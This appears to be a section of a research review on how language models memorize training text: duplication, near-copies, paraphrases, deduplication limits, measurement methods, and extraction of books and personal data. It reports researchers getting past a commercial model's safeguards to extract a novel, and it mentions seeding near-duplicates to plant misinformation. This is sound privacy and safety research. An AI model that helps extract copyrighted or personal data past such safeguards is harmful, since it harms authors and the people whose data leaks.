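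Based on their results, Wei and colleagues recommend training on more data overall and putting sensitive text early in training. But the 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts with 64 copies even in the larger corpus, and the timing experiments used only the 1-billion-parameter model. The team describes its tests as lower bounds on memorization, since a better prompt might recover text that the tests missed. The timing results suggest that copies are riskier in midtraining, where developers concentrate the text they value most and little pretraining follows.

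### Which personal details a model memorizes

The invented biographies let the team compare different facts from the same document. Each biography followed a template and gave a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long random identifier. All the facts in a given biography were therefore duplicated the same number of times.

The number of these details a tester could recover depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included all the surrounding text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens produced the missing detail almost every time after only 16 copies. When the prompt included only the person's name, the success rate was much lower. Carlini and colleagues had already found that longer prompts reveal more memorized text. The same effect matters for privacy because someone who already knows most of the facts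 about a person is best placed to extract another.

Recall also depended on the kind of detail. The models reproduced email addresses with high accuracy under every type of prompt. They could complete the random identifier when given the full biography, but not when given only the name, which they usually followed with a generic sentence. Details that came later in the biography were generally harder to recover from a short prompt. When given only the name, the nationality and a list of candidate occupations, the models picked the right occupation less than half the time, even for heavily copied biographies where they got nearly all other details right.

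Some correct answers did not come from memorization. The models trained without insertions could often guess a nationality from a name, because names and nationalities go together in ordinary text. A random identifier has no such connection, so a correct answer is strong evidence of memorization. Models did memorize these identifiers, which shows that text does not have to be predictable in advance to be memorized.

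Wei and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how easily the 1-billion-parameter model memorized passages from popular and obscure books, and only a slight difference in the larger model. They had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize because people discuss those books all over the web.

### When the same text appears in different arrangements

Copies of the same document can produce different training examples. Many models, especially those for code, learn to fill gaps as well as to continue text. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, then puts the middle last. The model learns to predict the middle from the text on both sides. If the cuts fall in different places each time, ten copies of a document give ten different arrangements.

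von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same 103 billion tokens, of which about 5% came from book excerpts. One model trained on text in its normal order. The other trained on rearranged versions of all the book excerpts and half of the web text. The excerpts were 4,096 tokens long and fell into 12 groups of 2,810, with between 1 and 128 repeats per group. The two researchers balanced the groups by how predictable the excerpts were to a model trained only on web text, so simplicity could not explain the differences between groups.

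They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. Out of roughly 337,000 passages, 3,279 (about 1.0%) were extractable from the normally trained model and 2,230 (about 0.7%) from the other. These rates are low partly because the test started at random points in the excerpts, and both models were much better at continuing from an excerpt's opening.

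With normal training, the extraction rate rose quickly at first and then began to level off, consistent with the logarithmic relation that Carlini and colleagues found. With fill-in-the-middle training, the rate was low after a few repeats but rose roughly in a straight line, and at 128 repeats it was slightly higher than with normal training. For longer passages, fill-in-the-middle training needed more repeats to catch up.

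The normally trained model assigned high probability to more long exact passages, while the fill-in-the-middle model was slightly better at recovering approximate or partial matches. This is likely because normal training repeats the same predictions for every copy of a text, which makes one long continuation very probable. Fill-in-the-middle training rearranges the copies, so the model is trained on many partial reconstructions. A developer who tests only for long exact passages could therefore underestimate how much a fill-in-the-middle model has memorized.

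Even after this training, the text before a passage mattered more than the text after it. The model's perplexity on the target was about 28 when all 100 tokens of context came before it and about 60 when they all came after it. Replacing the true beginning with text from another book almost eliminated recall.

The study covers up to 128 repeats and models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, so the linear trend may not hold beyond that range. But it shows that the relation between repeats and memorization depends on the training objective, so no single curve applies to all models.

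### What models memorize besides whole copies

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, asked what else makes a text likely to be memorized. They fine-tuned several models for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources: web pages, books, mathematics, code, chat logs and emails from the energy company Enron. They ran the 50-token test and excluded sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning. One of the models, Pythia-1.4B, memorized 0.015% of the web sequences and 4.6% of the emails.

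The team then trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize, using only measurements from the model before fine-tuning. They removed exact and near copies from the classifier's data so that it couldn't rely on the number of whole copies, but the fine-tuning runs still included those copies. The results therefore show what else distinguishes memorized sequences, but not what a model would memorize from a deduplicated dataset.

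The classifier still worked well. Given one memorized sequence and one other, the version for Pythia-1.4B ranked the memorized one higher 90% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the source. One useful measurement was how much the loss on a sequence fell after a single training step on that sequence alone. For web text, the average relative fall was 13 times as large for memorized sequences as for others. This supports the suspicion about the early studies. Some text is quicker to learn, and a control for text that models can already complete would miss much of it.

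But much of this quick learning comes from the repetition of shorter runs of text. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized sequences with others that had started at about the same loss and improved by about the same amount. They counted how often the eight-token runs in each continuation occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among the mathematical sequences that Pythia-1.4B learned quickly, the median count was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the rest. Emails didn't show this pattern for eight-token runs, which the team attributes to the headers and disclaimers many emails share, but they did for 32-token runs.

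The team's examples of memorized text include automatically generated code, long rows of numbers, disclaimers from property listings and prompts from an exam-practice website. Several of the memorized web sequences are the same cookie notice, cut at different points. Comparing whole 128-token sequences misses such matches, because each sequence contains a different part of the notice and different text around it. A few examples are famous passages, such as part of the American Declaration of Independence, which probably appeared many times in the pretraining data.

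On the chat logs, the number of whole copies remained the best predictor. When Borkar and colleagues kept the duplicates in the classifier's data, the number of copies and the text's compressibility together ranked pairs correctly 96% of the time for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 79% for measurements based on the loss.

Larger models memorized more in fine-tuning as well. Across five Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorization rate by about 2.5 for chat logs, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for web text. With only five sizes, these factors are uncertain; for code, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.2. The largest model memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest one did, plus many others.

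### Can a model memorize text it has seen once?

Verbatim memorization after a single exposure appears to be rare. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that 94% of the sequences memorized by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 30 times over the whole training run.

The remaining 6% may not be true exceptions. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), apparent cases of memorization from one exposure are often reconstructions of templates or common patterns. If a licence appears once with a certain company's name but thousands of times with other names, a model can produce the text around the name without learning anything from that copy. A count of exact copies would record that version of the licence as a memorized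 text with one occurrence.

Huang and colleagues also inserted 100 new passages into the training of Pythia models to study how the models reproduced them. They swapped internal states between models and found that over half of the swaps that produced memorized tokens relied only on components for general language modelling. A model seems to reproduce a passage partly through general prediction, with a few specific memories at points where that prediction would be wrong. This would explain why ordinary prose needs fewer specific memories than a random string of the same length.

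A single exposure can still have an effect. The increase in accuracy after one copy of a test question shows that a model can retain a short fact after far fewer exposures than it needs to recite a page. A single copy can also be riskier in a small dataset, where it makes up a larger share of the training data and less other text interferes with it.

### Why some memorization may be necessary

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman also looks at single examples, and argues on theoretical grounds that a learner has to memorize rare cases to get similar ones right later. He considers cases drawn from many types, some common and some rare, where the other types don't reveal the label of a type that appears only once.

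Whether this matters depends on how common such types are. Suppose a training set has n examples, and half of all cases belong to rare types that each make up 1/n of the total. Each of these n/2 types has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the training set, so the types that appear once account for about 18% of future cases. A learner that does not memorize single examples has to guess on those cases.

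Now suppose that each rare type is a hundred times rarer, and there are a hundred times as many of them. About half of the training examples will then be the only one of their type, but those types will account for only about 0.5% of future cases. Memorizing these examples helps very little, because almost none of their types will come up again. Feldman's argument therefore assumes that enough of the types that appear once in the training data are common enough to appear again.

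The learner also can't tell in advance which rare examples are worth memorizing. An unusual but correct example and a mislabelled one may each appear only once and contradict the general pattern. If enough of these examples are useful, the learner is most accurate when it memorizes all of them, including errors and private details that will never help.

Removing extra copies of a text reduces memorization without losing any of the benefit that Feldman describes. A training method that suppressed everything a language model learned from single examples would also reduce memorization, but it could make the model less accurate on rare subjects.

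## Which altered copies still act as duplicates

Deduplication filters use a fixed definition of a copy, such as a shared, unbroken run of 50 tokens or a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. Training has no such threshold, and two texts reinforce each other to the extent that they change the model's weights in the same way. A page can therefore differ enough from another to pass the filter and still strengthen the model's memory of that other page.

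Many altered copies remain after deduplication. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that most pipelines compare whole documents, although repeated content often covers only part of one. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that even aggressively deduplicated corpora retain near-duplicates and paraphrased templates. How much this matters depends on how much an altered copy adds to memorization compared with an exact one.

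### Measuring an altered copy against an exact one

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured directly which altered copies still act as duplicates in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They used Llama-2 7B to generate 200 passages of 100 tokens each, and inserted about half of them, chosen at random, into a collection of 100 public-domain books. Each chosen passage went into one book ten times, once in its original wording and nine times with changes. They then trained an existing model, in most experiments GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books for one epoch.

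They measured memorization by membership inference. For each original passage, they divided the trained model's loss by the loss of Llama-2, which corrects for passages that are easy to predict anyway. They then calculated how well this ratio separated the inserted passages from the others. To calibrate the result, they repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies and looked for the number of exact copies, ν, that gave the same separation. Each altered copy is then worth

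ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

exact copies. The formula subtracts one because the original passage is always among the ten. In one run, nine copies with ten replaced tokens, plus the original, had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60.

The table gives the averages over five runs for GPT-Neo.

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
| --- | --- |
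| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

Two copies with ten changed tokens each add more to memorization than one exact copy. The paper's headline figure, that an altered copy contributes up to 0.8 times as much as an exact one, applies to copies with about five changed tokens. Results for Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B were similar.

The replaced tokens were in different places in each copy, so each copy preserved different fragments of the original. The model apparently combined these fragments, which is why the team calls the effect mosaic memory. When the team cut a passage into blocks of 20 tokens and put ten random tokens between them, a copy still had a value of 0.70. Scattering the same blocks separately through the training data gave 0.48, so the model must have learned some of the connections between blocks across the random tokens. Changing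 the order of tokens lowered the value more than inserting random ones did. Reversing the relative order of just 10% of token pairs lowered it to about 0.53.

Membership inference can detect a memory too weak for the model to recite the passage, so Shilov and colleagues also tested recitation. They prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of each passage and scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for phrases shared with the original. For GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, the average score was 0.06 after a single copy and 0.31 after ten exact copies. When nine of the ten copies each had ten tokens replaced, it was 0.17. The altered copies therefore produced a little under half the gain of exact ones, noticeably less than the membership results would imply. Even after ten exact copies, the model continued only 5 of the 100 passages perfectly.

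### Why wording matters more than meaning

The replacements in these experiments usually made sense in context, because they came from another language model's ten most likely predictions. When ten tokens were replaced with random words instead, the value of a copy fell from 0.65 to 0.54. Replacing 15 tokens with sensible words gave 0.52, so keeping the meaning roughly intact was worth slightly less than keeping five more of the original tokens.

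Paraphrases gave similar results. Shilov and colleagues had three models reword each passage and counted how many of the original's 97 four-token runs also appeared in the paraphrases.

| Copies made by | Shared four-token runs | Value of one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B paraphrase | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B paraphrase | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o paraphrase | 29 | 0.34 |
| 25 random replacements | 33 | 0.29 |
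| 15 random replacements | 53 | 0.43 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more. Copies with 15 random words often no longer made sense, yet they contributed more than any of the paraphrases. But the GPT-4o paraphrases contributed slightly more than copies with 25 random words, even though they shared fewer runs of words with the original. Meaning, or at least fluent text, may therefore contribute a little.

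Another experiment tested altered copies of passages that were close to nonsense. Relative to exact copies, these contributed about as much to memorization as altered copies of ordinary text did. That is hard to explain if the model relies mainly on meaning.

In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, a news article from Imperial College London, where the team works, Ntumba (2026) writes that partially modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. In the study, this was true of text with a few changed words but not of paraphrases. The article gives the example of a team whose members each ask a chatbot for help with the same confidential project. If the developer trains on those chats, the study suggests that the main risk of verbatim memorization comes from passages that several people paste in with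 small edits. Separate descriptions of the project in different words would add much less.

All the models in the study had at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they were briefly trained further on 8.8 million tokens instead of being trained from scratch. Shilov and colleagues caution that meaning may play a larger part in bigger models. Their results contain a weak hint of this. The smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, gained slightly more from altered copies relative to exact ones than the larger versions did, which could mean that small models depend more on surface wording. But the versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters behaved alike.

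### How many altered copies survive deduplication

The team then looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had removed documents that shared most of their 13-token runs with another document, which cut the source data by 49.6%. More than 700,000 different 100-token sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions, and scaled up the counts. On average, a sequence had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. If each of the 4,000 closest copies counted as 0.6 of an exact copy, they would equal 2,400 exact copies, more than twice the number that an exact search finds. This estimate is rough because values like 0.6 come from experiments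 with nine altered copies and may not hold for thousands.

Removing repeated 50-token passages would help only partly. Two edits to a 100-token sequence, one about a third of the way from each end, leave no run of 50 tokens in common with the original. The team estimated that about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of the original would remain after this filtering, and 6,000 within 30. Typical examples in the corpus include software licences with different formatting and Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template but differ in the name and a few facts.

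Natural copies like these can be more effective than artificial ones with the same number of edits. When the team inserted altered copies from SlimPajama into the books, those with 21 to 30 edits were worth 0.67 of an exact copy, compared with about 0.4 for artificial copies with 25 replacements. Natural edits probably cluster in a few places and leave longer stretches intact. In a separate test with artificial copies, cutting tokens from one end of a passage weakened the copy's effect less than removing the same number from throughout the passage.

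These counts describe heavily repeated text, and most passages in the corpus probably have few or no altered copies. But the early memorization studies counted only exact copies, so they will have missed many altered ones. The team's earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), examined the Pile, the corpus that Carlini and colleagues used in studying GPT-Neo. It reports that nearly 30% of repeated sequences had at least one altered copy with no more than four replaced tokens. For 10% of them, there were as many altered copies as exact ones.

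The earlier paper was about copyright traps, unique sentences that an author hides in published work to check later whether a model has trained on it. A trap needs many repeats to be detectable, but deduplication would delete exact repeats, so the author can vary a few tokens in each one. Shilov and colleagues note that someone could use the same method to make a model memorize misinformation.

### When a translation acts like a copy

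Kazdan and colleagues tested whether a translation is almost as good as a new document, as it would be if only wording mattered. They took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, and made altered versions of each. Some had swapped characters, missing words or odd capitalization, and others were translations into Chinese, French or German. For a range of models, they compared each original's gradient with the gradients of its altered versions and of unrelated English documents.

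In weaker models, the gradients for a document and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English pages, and sometimes less similar. In more capable models, the gradients for the translated pair were consistently more similar than those for the unrelated pages. Early in training, the similarity of two gradients barely indicated whether the texts had the same meaning. It became a better indicator as training continued, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps.

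This supports the idea that the number of duplicates in a corpus depends on the model, but it doesn't show that a translation is as redundant as an exact copy. Kazdan and colleagues define effective duplicates as having nearly the same gradient, which is a much stricter requirement than being more similar than unrelated pages.

### Why large corpora contain more near-repeats than small samples suggest

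Larger models also train on more text, so the same content is more likely to recur in their training data. To measure this, Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 192 million documents from the same collection. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour, the one with the most similar embedding.

Neighbours get closer in any growing sample, because more points share the same space. If the points are spread evenly over d dimensions, the average gap between neighbours, defined as one minus their cosine similarity, shrinks in proportion to

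N^(−2/d)

where N is the number of documents. With d = 20, for example, ten times as many documents would reduce the gap by about 21%. The measurements followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents. Beyond 10 million, the gap shrank much faster.

One likely reason is that a small sample rarely contains both members of a matching pair. Suppose a document has one close match among the 192 million. A random sample of a million documents that includes the document has about a 0.5% chance of also including its match, while a sample of 100 million has a 52% chance. A developer who checks a small sample for redundancy could therefore conclude that the corpus is far more varied than it is.

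The break came about ten times earlier in Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million documents written by a language model. This suggests that synthetic text runs out of new content sooner, and developers increasingly use it to supplement web data. The comparison covers only one synthetic corpus and one embedding model, so the factor of ten may not apply to others. Prompting for more varied subjects might delay the break.

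### How many documents a repetitive corpus is worth

Kazdan and colleagues combine the two trends in a formula for effective sample size, the number of unrelated documents that would give an equally reliable average gradient. Suppose a model trains on n documents drawn at random from K equally common meanings. Each document's gradient minus the overall average gradient leaves a remainder, whose average squared length is σ². For two different documents with the same meaning, the dot product of their remainders averages ρσ². Here ρ measures how similarly the model treats the two documents, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and is not the value of an altered copy described above. For documents with different meanings, they assume the dot product averages zero.

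Averaging n of these remainders and squaring the result gives n terms of σ² from each document paired with itself, and n(n − 1) terms from pairs of different documents. Two documents share a meaning with probability 1/K, so each of those pairs contributes ρσ²/K on average. Dividing the total by n² gives

σ²/n × (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With m unrelated documents, the same quantity would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

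m = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

A corpus might have a billion documents (n = 10⁹) with 100 million distinct meanings (K = 10⁸). If ρ is 0.1, the denominator is about 2 and the corpus is equivalent to 5 × 10⁸ unrelated documents. If a stronger model has a ρ of 0.5, the denominator is about 6 and the same corpus is equivalent to only 1.7 × 10⁸. Adding more documents with the same meanings then hardly helps, because m can't rise far above K/ρ, which is 2 × 10⁸ here. Ten times as many documents would raise the effective sample size by less than a fifth.

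These values of ρ are illustrative rather than measured, and the formula describes how much the gradients overlap, not how much the model learns. When some meanings are much more common than others, Kazdan and colleagues replace K with 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the documents. If a single template made up 1% of a corpus, this number could not exceed 10,000, even if every other page were unique. At a ρ of 0.5, a billion documents would then count as about 20,000, which is plainly too pessimistic an estimate of what a model could learn from them.

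### Training on a limited pool of documents

Kazdan and colleagues tested how lower variety affects the loss by training models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. They compared each model with one that used the same amount of computation but saw almost no repeats. The smallest models did about as well with a small pool as with fresh text, but the gap grew with model size. A developer who tested a small pool only on small models would therefore have greatly overestimated how well a large model would do.

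These runs used exact repeats as a stand-in for texts with the same meaning, because the team could not afford to train models large enough to recognize shared meaning. The team calls exact repeats a worst case. The larger models also trained on more text, as is standard for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. With the usual fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest model would have seen each document about ten times as often as the smallest. Much of the extra harm in larger models could therefore come from more repeats, even if all the models respond to repeats in the same way.

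The team fitted the relative increase in loss, Δ, with the formula

Δ = a × C^β × K^(−γ)

where C is the computation used in training, K is the size of the pool, and a, β and γ are constants. The fitted γ was close to 1, so halving the pool roughly doubles the penalty. The formula predicted the final losses with an average error of 0.77%. When the team estimated K from the similarity of neighbouring documents instead of using the true number, the error rose only to 0.90%. This is useful because nobody knows the number of distinct meanings in a real corpus.

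A simpler formula, in which the penalty depended only on the number of repeats, badly underestimated the harm to the largest model trained on the smallest pool. Kazdan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that stronger models are more sensitive to meaning. But exact copies produce identical gradients at any given set of weights in a model of any size, so sensitivity to meaning can't explain a difference between runs with exact repeats. A more likely cause is that larger models memorize repeated text more readily.

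### Reciting a text and learning from it

Shilov and colleagues measured memory for particular passages, while Kazdan and colleagues measured the overall change that a text makes to the weights. The two lines of research therefore seem to disagree about whether meaning matters, and Shilov and colleagues even suggest that removing text with similar wording may improve training efficiency more than removing text with similar meaning. To recite a passage, a model has to assign a high probability to each of its tokens in the right order. A French translation can teach the model everything an English article reports, but it gives little information about the article's exact wording. The translation can therefore be largely redundant as a source of knowledge and still do little to make the English text extractable.

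Training on text with the same meaning as a test question can affect a model about as much as training on an exact copy. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on half the questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Exact copies raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and so did rewritten versions with the same underlying problem. In both cases, accuracy rose just as much on the half of the questions left out of training. Training on the texts in Olmo's own data that were most similar to the questions, but not duplicates of them, made almost no difference, so a similar topic was not enough to raise accuracy.

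On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, exact wording did matter. Exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half of the questions the model had trained on and by 9 on the other half, probably because the model partly recalled particular answers. Rewritten versions raised accuracy by only 2 points on the questions they were based on and by 7 on the others. However, the training data also included worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the improvement may come from those solutions rather than the questions.

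Ordinary filters miss nearly all such rewritten questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found naturally occurring examples in Olmo 3's training data for every MBPP task, and none of the filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. A developer who wants to prevent recitation should look for looser matches in wording, while one who wants to avoid redundant training or inflated test scores also has to compare meaning. But deleting everything with the same meaning would go too far, because removing the French versions of familiar content, for example, would leave a model less text to learn French from.

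## What memorized text leaks, and how much deduplication prevents

### When a match is evidence of memorization

A model can reproduce some of its training text word for word without having memorized it, so a match alone is weak evidence of memorization. For example, a chatbot can repeat a training sentence that a user puts in the prompt, but it can repeat a newly written sentence just as well.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, the 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues, gives a less obvious example. An earlier method searched for a prompt that made a model output a chosen sentence, and counted the sentence as memorized if the prompt was shorter. The team used this method to make Llama 2 13B output a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training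 had ended. So although the model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, this method can't show that it did.

To separate memorization from prediction, a tester can run the same procedure on passages from the training data and on controls, which are passages the model can't have seen. The controls should match the training passages in source, format and length. The model's scores on the controls then show how well it does through prediction alone.

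Cooper and colleagues turned this comparison into a conformal test, which limits the rate of false alarms whatever the distribution of the scores. The score can be, for example, the probability the model gives to a passage's ending after reading its opening. For a passage s and N controls, the tester computes

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

and claims memorization only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, at most nine controls may score as high as the passage. If the model had never seen the passage either, the passage would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top ten only 1% of the time.

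This limit applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checked 10,000 unseen passages would still wrongly flag about 100. Good controls also don't always exist. For example, a tester can't get new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones.

The team tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and the end of 2023, when the training data stops, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. After reading 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the seen passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. For 50-token endings, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the 2024 passages turned out to be text the model had seen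 in training.

Short endings therefore give more matches but weaker evidence. When the team scored endings by probability, a 10-token ending needed a probability of at least 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token ending needed only 0.0000089. The test had a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting that rate, the team found memorization in 2.64% of the long endings and 1.06% of the short ones.

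Counting very short matches can inflate estimates of how much text can be extracted from a model. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned commercial models. The study counted every run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, so each model had produced about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts included detailed summaries that may have given away some of the wording, and the study had no controls. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

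### What exact matching misses

Exact matching undercounts memorized text because it rejects copies with trivial changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted any continuation within five edits of the original 50 tokens as a near-verbatim copy.

A passage has too many near-copies to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two of the passage's 50 tokens gives more than a trillion versions. The team therefore used beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps the 20 most probable after each token. They then added up the probabilities of the finished continuations that were close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the chance that the model generates a near-copy. This method takes about as much computation as generating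 20 samples, whereas reliable estimates from sampling alone can require about 100,000.

The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data that OLMo 2 32B reproduced under each rule.

| Rule | Exact copies only | Up to five edits allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable token at every step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found fewer than a quarter of the passages that the broadest rule did. Match rates stayed close to zero on passages from after the training cutoff, so the broadest rule wasn't simply letting in false matches.

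Counting near-copies as well as exact copies made a bigger difference for larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, it added 76 overlapping passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. The test sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and under that rule the larger model could never produce the exact original for 1,289 of those 1,606 passages. One near-copy, which the model produced with a probability of 0.777, differed from the original only by a space after a dash. The researchers suggest that such variants may come from different editions of the novel in the training data.

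### Books in open-weight models

In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had trained models on. They picked 100 at random and chose the others by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

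The team moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model would produce the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one 50-token ending whose probability is above a chosen threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by one of the writers suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

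| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | At 10% | At 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

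Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized more than the other models, most had coverage below 2% at a probability threshold of 0.1%. An average over the collection would be misleading, because that model had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Coverage measures extraction piece by piece, and each piece needs a prompt from the book itself. For Harry Potter, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter, and it generated the whole book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports a 99.2% match with the original, with most of the differences in formatting and in British or American spelling.

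The controls make chance an implausible explanation. The team ran the same procedure on about 62,000 passages from a 2025 novel that Llama had not seen. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage fell short of the extraction threshold by a factor of more than a trillion.

Cooper and colleagues had suspected that popular books would be easier to extract because other sources repeat their text. The contrast between the two novels fits that explanation, but it remains a guess because outsiders can't count the copies in Llama's training data.

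### Memorized text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each book, using a newer book by the same author as the control. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping* without its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in Llama's training data. The threshold was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in the control, and it ranged from about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the author. Passages with a higher probability counted as memorized. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*.

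Much of this text is too improbable for anyone to extract in practice. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of getting one exact copy requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word, or 18.7% if near-copies count. The team therefore proposes that "extractable memorization" should mean text that passes the matched comparison and can be reproduced in a realistic number of attempts.

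### Books in commercial systems

Results for open-weight models don't carry over directly to commercial chatbots, because companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests and many also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. The digital marketing trade publication PPC Land reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel once the researchers had got around its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% for $2.44, without the researchers having to get around any safeguards, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% for $8.16. The longest unbroken copy was 9,070 words.

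Extraction from GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4% of the book because the model refused to continue at the ends of chapters. This result shows that a safeguard worked, but not how much of the book is in the weights. All four systems date from 2025 and their developers have released newer ones, so the percentages may not hold for the systems people use now.

### Personal data

Personal details are harder to test for because most are much shorter than 50 tokens. A short match can still be good evidence of memorization if the model would be unlikely to guess it. For example, the chance of guessing a random seven-digit phone number is one in ten million. An email address that combines a person's name and employer is much weaker evidence, because a model could guess it.

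Much of the evidence on real personal data comes from older systems. PPC Land describes a 2021 experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and 11 co-authors selected 1,800 suspicious passages from GPT-2's output and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text, some with personal contact details. The researchers had picked the most suspicious passages from a much larger output, so the one-in-three share isn't a leakage rate. In 2023, another team made ChatGPT output training data at 150 times its normal rate. A draft expert report for the Council of Europe also cites a study that extracted email signatures for about $200.

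These attacks show that someone with a modest budget could obtain real personal data, but they don't measure the risk to any particular person. One leaked phone number can harm a person, even if the model can't recite anything else about them. France's data protection authority, CNIL, requires developers to query their own models to find out what personal data the models retain.

### How often ordinary use produces copies

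Extraction experiments measure what a model can output, but Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have rarely studied how often people receive copies of training text without trying. The best-known figures come from the ongoing lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft.

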